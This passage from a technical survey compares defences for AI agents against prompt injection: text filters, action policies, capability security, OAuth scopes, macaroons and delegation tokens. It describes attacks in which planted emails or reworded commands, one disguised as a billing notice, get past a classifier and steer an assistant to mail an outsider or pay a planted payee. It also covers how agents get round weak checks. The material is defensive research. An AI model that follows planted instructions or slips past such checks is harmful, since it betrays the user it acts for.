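PIGuard, a classifier that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones got through. One of these presented the attacker's command as a billing notice about a change of account number, with no sentence that read like an instruction. Rewriting made no such difference against Progent, where 8.2% of the fixed attacks and 7.7% of the rewritten ones succeeded. These results are better evidence than the Qwen test for the claim that checks on actions are harder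 to evade by rewording than checks on text. The 7.7% is still a lower bound, because the attacker had few attempts and practised on a version of Progent with a different drafting model.

The last row of the table weakens the case for operator-run checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points and the task completion rate by almost 30. An operator who needs a guarantee for bank transfers may accept that tradeoff, but one who wants help with email probably won't.

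A fixed rule can also earn a perfect score too easily. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a chatbot three secrets and set an adaptive attacker on it. A filter outside the model, which blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Five defences without the filter gave up the secrets within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. But the scoring searched replies for the secrets in their literal form, and the filter blocked the same thing. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter and counted as safe. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for validating such safeguards.)

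### Who writes the policy and assigns the labels

A check is only as good as its policy, which someone has to write. In CaMeL, every tool needs its own policy function. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that a company with hundreds of services will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommends keeping them in one central policy language. Progent reduces this work by having a model draft the policies, but a person still has to approve any expansion of what the agent may do. The perfect result with human review assumed that the reviewer would immediately reject a malicious address, but a busy user may approve a request to add one without checking it.

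Policies are hardest to write when the user lets the agent decide what to do based on what it finds. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action open, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", and 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything. Progent and FIDES can protect open-ended requests mostly by refusing the resulting actions or asking the user.

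If the user asks the agent to send the summary to everyone still working on the project, the agent has to get the addresses from the emails, and FIDES treats a real colleague's address exactly as it treats Bob's.

Labels raise a similar problem. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, which guaranteed that their labels were correct. Nobody has a list of the attacks in a real mailbox. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request turns it into trusted data, and Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten. The software would then reliably approve the message to Bob, which it would otherwise have blocked.

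Some information leaks even when the labels are correct. If the agent buys the ticket only when an email confirms a meeting, the railway can infer that the meeting is on, though it receives none of the email's text. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove does not cover such leaks, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system.

Some harm requires no forbidden tool call. A planted email could get the isolated model to put a false deadline in the summary, and Alice would receive it in a message that every rule allows. Progent also cannot stop an attacker from steering the agent from one permitted choice to another. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different hotel, arguing that anyone who controls the hotel's listing could falsify the listing instead.

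### An operator who does not want the check

Each of these designs assumes that the user acts in good faith, and Ma and colleagues also explicitly trust the operator's software. This is reasonable for prompt injection, because the attacker is an outsider and the operator is one of the victims. But the designs don't address an operator who intends to commit fraud. Such an operator would never install Progent, or would write rules that allow the fraud.

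Honest operators also have a motive to remove the check. If an agent finishes half its tasks without Progent but only one in fifteen with it, its operator can remove Progent in a minute by restoring the two original addresses.

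## The case for checks at the resource, from object-capability security

An operator who removes Progent still has to get past the mail service's own rules, which no change on the operator's machines can alter. Supporters of resource-side checks argue from this fact:

1. An agent can do harm only by having an effect on some resource.
2. The resource receives every request that could have that effect.
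3. The resource applies its check whether or not the caller is honest.
4. So the check belongs at the resource.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on secure programming, states the claim about effects precisely. In Miller's model, a program can affect the outside world only by sending a message to an output device it has access to. But a screen is an output device too, and an agent can do harm through what it tells its user. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, tested a system that checks an agent's tool calls and found that some of the attacks it missed were aimed only at the text of the agent's answer. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reports a similar case, in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the hotel its user wanted but repeated the planted recommendation when it quoted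 the reviews in its answer. A check at the booking system could not have prevented this because the booking itself was correct, so the argument covers harmful actions but not misleading answers.

A resource receives every request made to it, provided there is no other way to access it, but it doesn't receive requests made to other resources. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes sequences of permitted actions that together leak information. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and later send a message outside the company. If different companies run the file store and the mail service, neither receives both requests. Tallam proposes that the agent's own enterprise check for such combinations, using a record of what the agent has already read in the session.

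The claim about honesty is also true, but more limited than it seems. The mail service applies its rules to every caller, but a hijacked assistant's requests carry a genuine credential. An incident from about 1977 shows how a check at the resource can work as designed and still fail.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. So that it could do this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

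SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing records. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a license to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system controlled the files and received every request to open one, so the compiler could not skip the check. The user had no right to touch BILL, but the request came from the compiler, which had that right.

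Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the code before anyone had thought of that name, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the license.

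Tymshare then added a system call that let a program specify whether it was using its own authority or its user's. With the user's authority, the request to open BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had to protect other things besides files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

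Hardy traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority, the license from Tymshare and the permissions of whoever ran it. The compiler asked to open a file by giving only its name, and the operating system approved the request if any of the compiler's permissions allowed it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right person.

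An assistant with its user's full mailbox credential is in the same position as the compiler. When it asks to email Bob, it supplies an address, and the mail service accepts the request because the user may email anyone. Connecting the assistant to more services makes this worse. The security company Semgrep points out in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that an agent connected to files, a database, email and a command line has permission to use all of them at every step. Text planted in an email can then lead it to run a command on the user's machine.

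### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems record permissions in access lists, each attached to a resource and naming the users who may use it. A capability is instead an unforgeable reference to a resource, held by a program, that also gives the program permission to use it.

Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities are equivalent only as a snapshot of permissions, because the two kinds of system have different rules for how permissions change and how programs use them. The snapshot can be drawn as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, where each cell shows what the program may do with the resource. An access list is one column of this table, and a program's list of capabilities is one row.

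With access lists, a program needs a separate way to name a resource, such as a filename. The name can therefore come from one party and the permission from another, which is how Tymshare lost its billing records. Hardy's advice, as Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes it, is "don't separate designation from authority", and a capability keeps the name and the permission together.

Access lists also need a fairly stable set of names, so in practice they name user accounts and not individual runs of a program. A mailbox's access list can include the user's assistant, but it can't easily give the assistant different permissions for this morning's task and this afternoon's. A capability system can give each run its own permissions.

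Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed the capability model in 1966. In their design, as Miller describes it, every running process has a list of capabilities that the operating system protects. The process refers to an entry by its position, as in "write to item 3". The process cannot edit the list, so it cannot invent a capability, and it cannot even request a resource that isn't on the list. Some programming languages provide the same protection by not letting programs turn a number into a reference. Services on a network have no shared operating system to protect such a list, so they use cryptography instead.

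Under this scheme, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user would have no capability for BILL and so could not supply one.

Miller sets out four ways in which a program can come to hold a reference:

- **Initial conditions:** the program already held it when the system started.
- **Parenthood:** the program created the thing it refers to, and is at first the only holder.
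- **Endowment:** whoever created the program held the reference and built it in.
- **Introduction:** another program, which has references to both parties, sends it in a message.

These are the only four ways to get a reference, so two groups of programs with no reference between them can never make contact. In Miller's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Miller treats text and numbers as data, which give information but no access, so knowing Bob's address is not the same as holding a reference to him. The assistant can learn from the stranger's email that Bob exists without gaining a way to write to him.

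That protection requires the system to keep data separate from capabilities. Miller and colleagues note that nearly all capability systems do so, but that in some designs a capability is just a string of characters. In such a system, a stranger could email an assistant a working permission to write to the stranger's inbox, and the assistant, if hijacked, could use it.

### Weaker permissions and permissions that end

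In Miller's model, a bare reference gives full and permanent access. A programmer who wants to give less puts another object in front of the resource. Suppose the user's software has full access to the mail service. It can create a forwarding object that holds this access, and give the assistant a reference only to that object. The forwarder takes text, addresses it to Alice and passes it to the mail service. The assistant cannot change the recipient, and the forwarder stops working after one message.

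The assistant's only permission to send mail is now "send this summary to Alice." The stranger's email may still lead the model to try to send Bob a copy, but no request the assistant can make will do so. A similar object could hold the payment card and allow the purchase of only one train ticket, for at most $200.

Deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one is called *attenuation*. The assistant could weaken its permission further before passing it to another agent, for example by limiting the length of the message, but it can't get back what the forwarder leaves out. Tallam applies the same rule to chains of agents. If a user delegates to one agent, which delegates to a second, and the parties in the chain hold the sets of permissions *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ, the last agent may use only

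*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

less any permissions that have expired.

Forwarders also let a programmer withdraw a permission. In a design from 1974 that Miller calls the *caretaker*, the programmer creates a forwarder and a switch, gives away the forwarder and keeps the switch. The forwarder passes on messages only while the switch is on, so turning it off cuts off the recipient and anyone the recipient gave the forwarder to. Several researchers had written that capability systems cannot revoke access. Miller and colleagues reply that the recipient keeps its capability but can no longer reach the resource through it. The caretaker is not enough if the resource might return a direct reference to itself in an answer. For that case Miller uses a *membrane*, which wraps every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a forwarder controlled by the same switch.

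Object-capability theory is about what a request should carry. It leaves open who should check the request, and so who should run the forwarder. If the forwarder runs on the operator's computer, the operator still has the full mailbox credential and can remove the forwarder as easily as it can remove Progent. The forwarder becomes a resource-side check only if the mail service itself issues a permission to send one message to Alice and refuses any other request made with that permission.

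### An assistant that may write to anyone

The errand suits capabilities because the user named Alice. Suppose the user instead asks the assistant to reply to any of the morning's mail that needs an answer. It then needs permission to write to Alice, Bob and anyone else who has written. Whether the mail service issues one permission for the whole mailbox or a separate one for each correspondent, the assistant can write to Bob, and planted text can lead it to do so.

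With capabilities, a programmer could have protected the billing records by writing code that always used one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but does not guarantee it, because the program must also keep track of what each permission is for. As an example of failing to do so, they describe someone who walks up to a locked door and tries every key on the ring.

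The compiler in "The Confused Deputy" went wrong because its requests could not specify whose authority it was using. An agent with capabilities can specify this, but its language model still has to choose the permission that fits the purpose of each call, and text that an attacker has planted in the model's input can change that choice.

Capabilities do limit the damage. Miller distinguishes *permission*, a direct right to use a resource, from *authority*, which includes effects a program can cause by getting another program to act. The stranger has no permission to use the mailbox, but has authority over it if the assistant follows any instructions in its incoming email.

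Nobody can calculate exactly how much authority the stranger will gain, because that depends on how the model behaves. Miller's answer is to calculate something larger. Let *E* be the unknown set of effects the stranger will be able to cause. Let *T* be the set that would be possible if every program the stranger can reach misused every reference it has or could obtain. Between them is *B*, which takes into account the known behaviour of a few trusted programs. Then

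*E* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *T*.

*T* is easy to work out from the references alone but often too large to be useful. For the errand, it includes the possibility that the forwarder hands the assistant the whole mailbox. To calculate *B*, an engineer can assume the worst about the language model and rely on the forwarder's few lines of code. Writing to Bob is then outside *B*, and therefore outside *E*, whatever the email contains. For the morning's mail, writing to Bob is inside *B*, so the analysis does not rule it out.

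Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found the same limit when they designed AgentCap. An agent with permission to pay bills may read a transaction record in which an attacker has planted a new payee. If the agent then pays that payee, the operation is permitted but the recipient is wrong. AgentCap therefore also checks whether the recipient appears in text the operator trusts, much as FIDES does. A bank could not run that check alone, because it has no record of where the agent found the name.

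### Agents built on capabilities

AgentCap puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the agent declares a purpose, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a short-lived permission for that action. In the banking policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call and is issued only if the agent has already obtained permission to check the balance. For the declared purpose, the system checks only that it is on the approved list for that tool. It does not treat the purpose as evidence of good faith, because the model supplies it.

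Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested this on attacked tasks from two benchmarks, 949 from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. The table shows the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action, and how far task completion fell when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Agent model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
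| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 5.9 points |

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 78.4% of tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent, which used rules written by a model. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, and operators can't read future requests in advance. The test also used a fixed set of attacks. Apart from attacks on the agent's answer, those that still worked on GPT-4o used arguments that the rules didn't check or data that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

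TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, applies its rules before anything runs. The agent writes short programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it was not given. Secret files arrive in a wrapper that lets only code without capabilities work on their contents, so that code cannot send the contents anywhere. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. In 10 of these 13 leaks, the user had asked for the secrets directly or under a false pretext, so the method can protect secrets from a hostile user as well as from a planted email. TACIT does not control what other programs do once the agent has started them.

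These results show that capability rules can work for agents, but they are not evidence for putting the check at the resource, because both systems run on the operator's side and the operator can remove them. Tallam's design is also for the enterprise that uses the agent. Tallam has measured the design's policy engine but has not tested the whole system with a live agent.

Semgrep proposes putting the check at the server. An agent summarizing quarterly reports would request permission to read one folder for five minutes, and the server would refuse any call beyond that. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files, the agent might obey it, but the server would reject the call. Semgrep offers no test results. During one stage of its planned transition, servers would accept the new permissions but fall back on the agent's ordinary broad access when a call came without one. A hijacked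 agent could then avoid the check by leaving the permission out.

Hardy warned in 1988 that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. In a mailing-list post about *Capability Myths Demolished*, the security researcher Peter Gutmann (2015) objected more generally that anyone can demolish a "myth" with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped build, is a partial answer. Hardy reports that it performed very well, and that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. But KeyKOS used capabilities from the start, whereas a mail service would have to add them to a system with millions of existing users.

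### Permissions granted in stages

Limiting a permission to exactly one task requires knowing what the task needs, and often nobody knows until the agent has started. This is why Progent did so badly on AgentDyn's tasks. AgentCap can also refuse a legitimate payment if the recipient's name appears nowhere in trusted text. Rules written in advance can also conflict with each other. In AgentCap's customer service policy, no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because the rules about prerequisite permissions conflicted with the rules about which permissions an agent could not hold together. A tool that analyses the policy before use found the mistake.

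Supporters of capabilities reply that an agent can receive its permissions in stages. The assistant would start with permission to read the project emails. If it then discovered that a colleague needed the summary too, it would request a single-use permission to write to that person. TACIT does something similar with files. Access to a folder lasts only for the block of code that requested it, and the compiler rejects code that tries to keep the access for later.

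*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to agents that change while they run. Such an agent can load new skills, write its own tools and start other agents, but none of this gives it new permissions over existing resources. For some operations, the software shows a person a preview and waits for a decision, and the person can approve a single use. The operator can also limit what the agent can request during the whole task. In 12 runs of Zhang's main workflow test with a real language model, the agent did nothing unsafe. Zhang says this result describes one configuration and does not claim that the system eliminates prompt injection.

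Granting permissions in stages shortens the time a hijacked agent has to misuse each one, but it leaves open who decides on the next grant. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, it may request permission to write to Bob with the same explanation it would give for a real colleague. If software approves both requests, granting permissions in stages has not helped. A person's approval is not a sure safeguard either. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* warns that people tire of such prompts and tend to ignore them.

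Hardy's solution for the compiler suggests a way to avoid the prompt. In his solution, the user who chooses the output file supplies the permission to write to it in the same act. An assistant could ask its user to pick the recipients from an address book, and the mail service could create a permission for each person picked. Text in an email could not add recipients, because only the user would pick them. But a user who asked the assistant to find out who is still working on the project would have to do part of the job themselves.

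## How tokens carry limited authority to a service

A mail service can't inspect the assistant's computer to check which references its programs hold, so a request must include proof of any limited permission, such as permission to write to Alice but not to Bob. Web services use *tokens* for this. A token is a cryptographically protected message that the sender attaches to a request. It either lists what the holder may do or points to a record that does.

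### From consent to the service's check

Software usually gets a token through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give one company's software access to an account at another without handing over a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OAuth calls the software that wants access the *client* and the service that holds the account the *resource server*. An *authorization server* asks the user for consent and issues the tokens. The mail provider can run that server itself or leave it to another company.

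Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the full sequence for agents. Applied to the mailbox, it runs as follows:

1. The assistant's software sends the mail service a request without a token. The service refuses, and its reply gives the location of the authorization server and the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named bundle of permissions, such as "send mail".
2. The client makes up a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. It passes along the scopes, the address of the mail service and a scrambled version of the secret.
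3. The user logs in, reads what the client is asking for and agrees.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code.
5. The client sends the authorization server this code and the original secret. Someone who had intercepted the code would not have the secret. If the two match, the server returns an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for this service and covers the scope that the operation requires.

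The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for new access tokens. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user was offline. That suits an assistant that sends a summary every Monday, but one approval can then cover months of requests the user never sees.

The user consents before the agent has read any email. After that, the sixth step is the only check on a hijacked assistant's access to the mailbox, and it is based on the token and the request. If the token carries the scope "send mail", the message to Bob passes the check.

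### What the extensions to OAuth add

An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever has it. Several extensions, published in the numbered series of internet standards known as RFCs, narrow who can use a token, where it works or what it permits.

RFC 8707 lets the client name the service it wants a token for, so that other services can reject the token. This is called *audience restriction*. Without it, a dishonest railway that received an all-purpose token could present it to the mail service and read the user's email. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome to use.

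RFC 9449 makes a stolen token useless without the client's private key. The client creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and has the authorization server tie the token to the public key. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that signature against the public key.

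Unlike someone who has stolen a token, a hijacked assistant has the private key, and its software will sign the message to Bob just as it signs the one to Alice. Fett and colleagues discuss a close parallel, malicious code running inside a web application, and conclude that there is most likely no feasible defence against it at this layer. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, where a mail client would normally put the recipients.

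*Token exchange* can identify who is behind a request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version for agents, in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token. The new token names the user in one field and the agent in another, so the mail service can apply different rules to each. If the agent presents only the user's token, according to Descope, a company that sells login software, the new token impersonates the user and the service can't tell that an agent is involved. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an Internet-Draft from April 2026, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token.

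None of these three extensions would keep Bob off the recipient list, but RFC 9396 could. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell argue that a scope is too coarse to express a request such as a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. They replace it with a structured list of details. One of their examples is a request to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A", which includes the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows these details to the user, attaches them to the token, and enforces them together with the bank.

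A mail provider could define a similar permission with fields for the recipient and the number of messages. The assistant's operator can't add a limit such as "only to Alice" until the provider has done this, because the authorization server must reject any type of permission or any field it doesn't support.

Structured details also make attenuation harder to check, because whether one permission is narrower than another depends on what the fields mean at that service. For example, "write" may include "read" at one provider but not at another. Lodderstedt and colleagues say no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests, so each provider has to write its own.

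### Macaroons, which any holder can narrow

With OAuth, a client that wants a token with less authority normally has to ask the authorization server for one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The service creates the original token, and each holder can append *caveats*, which are conditions that a request must meet.

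The design rests on a standard function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The service picks a secret root key *K* and an identifier *id* and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

Each new caveat *c*ᵢ then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

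A macaroon with *n* caveats consists of *id*, the text of all the caveats, and the last code *s*ₙ. The scheme's security depends on leaving out the earlier codes.

Suppose the railway gives the user's software a macaroon that allows any booking on the user's account. It contains *id* and *s*₀. Before passing it to the assistant, the user's software adds three caveats:

- *c*₁: at most one purchase, so *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁);
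- *c*₂: price at most $200, so *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂);
- *c*₃: before midnight tonight, so *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃).

The assistant receives *id*, the three caveats and *s*₃. When it tries to buy a ticket for $180 at six in the evening, the railway uses *id* to find *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₃. If they match, nobody has altered the caveats, and the railway tests each one against the request. It can read the price from the request and the time from its own clock. To enforce the first caveat, which limits the assistant to one ticket, it also needs a record of earlier purchases under this macaroon, because the cryptography doesn't show how many tickets the assistant has already bought.

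The assistant can hand the job to a booking agent with a lower limit. It adds *c*₄, "price at most $150", computes *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄), and passes on the longer macaroon. If it wrote "price at most $500" instead, the $200 limit would still apply, because all the caveats must hold.

To drop the midnight deadline, the assistant would have to present *id*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ with the matching code *s*₂. It has never had *s*₂ and can't recover it from *s*₃, because the user's software used *s*₂ as the key when it computed *s*₃, and HMAC does not reveal its key. Changing $200 to $2,000 fails for the same reason, since the assistant would need *s*₁ to compute the code for the altered caveat.

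The protection works only against someone who never held the broader macaroon. The assistant still has *s*₃ after it has passed on *s*₄, and a hijacked assistant could give the booking agent the $200 version. The user's software still has *s*₀ and can book anything. The railway enforces all three caveats, but the user's side chose them and can avoid them by using the original macaroon. Only a caveat that the railway added before handing over the macaroon restricts an operator who doesn't want to be restricted.

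A caveat can also require approval from another party, such as a confirmation from an app on the user's phone. To add this caveat, the user's software creates a new key and encrypts two copies of it. The phone app can decrypt one copy, which also contains the condition to check. The railway can decrypt the other, because it is encrypted with the macaroon's latest code, which the railway can recompute. Once the user confirms, the app uses the new key to make a second, short-lived macaroon as proof, and the assistant presents both macaroons to the railway. The railway needs no prior relationship with the app's maker. This lets a service act on the user's wishes when it has no other way to learn them.

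Macaroons also have drawbacks. Only the service with the root key can verify one, since anyone else with that key could also forge them, so a bank could not check the railway's macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues sketch a public-key version that avoids this problem. The service must also be able to evaluate every caveat, because under the published procedure a request fails if the service can't confirm one. If the mail service has no rule for "recipient is Alice", adding that caveat blocks every message, including the one to Alice. Macaroon caveats can restrict an OAuth token's scope, audience and expiry, but in a talk, Madden (2024) put the lack of a standard first among the reasons not to use them.

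### The current rules for agents' tool servers

The Model Context Protocol has adopted some of OAuth's rules. Auth0 (2025), another login company, reports that the June 2025 revision classified tool servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to name the server they want a token for. The July 2026 revision keeps both rules. A tool server must check that each token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on tokens meant for others.

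The July revision also addresses the risk that a client using several authorization servers will confuse them. Before opening the browser, the client records which server it expects to answer. If the reply names a different server, the client must discard the reply so that it doesn't send the authorization code to an attacker's server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that relationships between clients and authorization servers need care because a typical deployment can involve several systems and organizations rather than one user and one application.

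The protocol makes all of this optional, so a tool server can comply without asking for a token. The rules cover servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs as a program on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, and the protocol doesn't limit what those credentials allow.

For scopes, the protocol recommends that clients start with few and ask for more when they need them. If the assistant has permission only to read mail and tries to send some, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token. If *S* is the set of scopes it has asked for so far and *R* is the set the server now requires, it asks for

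*S* ∪ *R*.

The authorization server can ask the user to approve this larger request. But the sequence has no step for giving a scope back, so an assistant that has finished reading and begins to send will hold both permissions. An attacker needs that combination to find something confidential and mail it out. In Progent, by contrast, permissions can shrink freely but need approval to grow.

The protocol allows finer control, because a server may work out the required scopes from the arguments of each call. A mail server could require a separate scope for each recipient, for example, but it would have to define those scopes itself. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) observes that the version of OAuth the protocol is based on protects tokens better than the older version but treats delegation and scope exactly the same way.

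### Tokens that name the agent and its task

South and colleagues want the service to have more information about who is making a request. They argue that a prompt can fail and a block in the operator's software leaves the service without information about the agent's limits. In one of their examples, a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats the agent as able to use everything a physician can. The agent can't process video, so it makes a diagnosis without a specialist's recorded assessment, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat.

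The framework uses three tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. Another identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The third, the *delegation token*, carries the user's signature and refers to the other two. It specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn that permission. A service that trusts the identity provider can verify all three tokens before it grants access.

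Deciding what to write in the delegation token is harder. South and colleagues distinguish *task scoping*, such as "draft a financial report", from *resource scoping*, such as "read this directory". They recommend building on resource scoping, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources even when someone has tricked the model. A user would write the limits in plain language, a model would translate them into formal rules, and the user would review the result. They leave open how reliably models can translate the limits. For the errand, resource scoping would confine the assistant to the project folder, but it would protect the outgoing mail only if the mail service treated each recipient as a separate resource.

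In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) combine an agent's identity and permission in a single signed token. The token names the agent, whoever granted the permission, the target service and the limits on the permission. The agent can prove that it is the one named by signing a random string sent by the service. When one agent delegates to another, it issues a new token tied to its own, and the service checks that no step in the chain adds permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, has a similar rule.

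In one example, a user gives an agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent a token that lets it hold seats worth up to $1,500, but not pay for them. Other agents hold hotel rooms and restaurant tables. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes the first tokens and issues new ones that permit payment of exact amounts. The user doesn't have to set precise limits before anyone knows the prices, and during the search a hijacked agent can at most make reservations.

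The design also keeps the keys in a separate program, called a *wallet*, that the language model can't read. Planted text therefore can't extract the keys, but it can still lead the flight agent to pick a bad flight within the budget. Subramanian and Sengupta present their design as a proposal and report no attacks against it. They concede that deciding whether a permission is really narrower depends on the subject matter. Lodderstedt and colleagues had found the same difficulty with structured requests.

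### A precise permission that becomes a general one

Even a perfect signature protects only the token's contents. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an assistant to send a particular summary to Alice. The operator's software records the recipient and content correctly, but the only matching scope it can get from the mail service is "send mail". The mail service then correctly validates the credential and delivers the summary to Bob, because the credential doesn't limit who can receive it.

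They state the condition that a correct translation must meet. Let *P* be the policy the user approved, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) everything those credentials and rules allow to happen. Let *α* translate these effects into the terms of the policy. Then

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧,

where ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the user permitted. With the "send mail" scope, the left side includes a message to Bob and the right side does not, so the condition fails.

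Agents often reach a service through a tool server, which is another place where a token's limits can be lost. The Model Context Protocol forbids a tool server from passing on the token it receives, so the server needs a separate token for the service behind it, such as a mail system. A limit in the first token applies at the mail system only if someone also writes it into the second.

To enforce the user's policy, the mail service would need the permitted recipient in a field that it checks. The content is harder to check because the summary doesn't exist when the user gives consent. The service could compare the message with a fingerprint of the approved text, but the user would have to approve the finished summary first. If the service offers neither check, only the operator can apply the limit, and it must do so before the request leaves its network.

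### Two delegates with one purchase each

Delegation can also break limits on quantity. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two others, each of which may also buy one. Neither delegate has more permission than the agent that appointed it, so a service that checks the chain for attenuation accepts both, and the user ends up with two items.

The Paris trip example has the same weakness. If Atlas gave four agents $1,500 each, every grant would be smaller than $5,000, but together the agents could spend $6,000. With a total budget *B* and grants *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, checking each chain establishes that every *b*ᵢ ≤ *B*. The user wanted total spending to stay within *B*, which a service can't check from any single token.

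The railway could prevent the sale of the second ticket if both agents' tokens came from the same original permission, as two macaroons derived from one parent do. It would keep one count for that permission, and for each sale it would check the count and reserve the ticket in a single indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests could not both use the last ticket allowed. If the agents went to different railways, neither railway would have the other's count. A system that receives both requests, such as the operator's gateway or, for the money, the bank that issued the card, would have to keep a shared count.

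Retries complicate the count. If a client receives no confirmation, it can repeat its request with the same identifier, and a service that supports this will recognize the duplicate. Ordinary software repeats the request exactly, but an agent may make a new plan after a timeout, such as choosing a later train or using another booking tool, so its second attempt looks like a new purchase. To recognize that attempt as a duplicate, the service would need an identifier for the user's task as well as for the request.

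### A permission withdrawn too late

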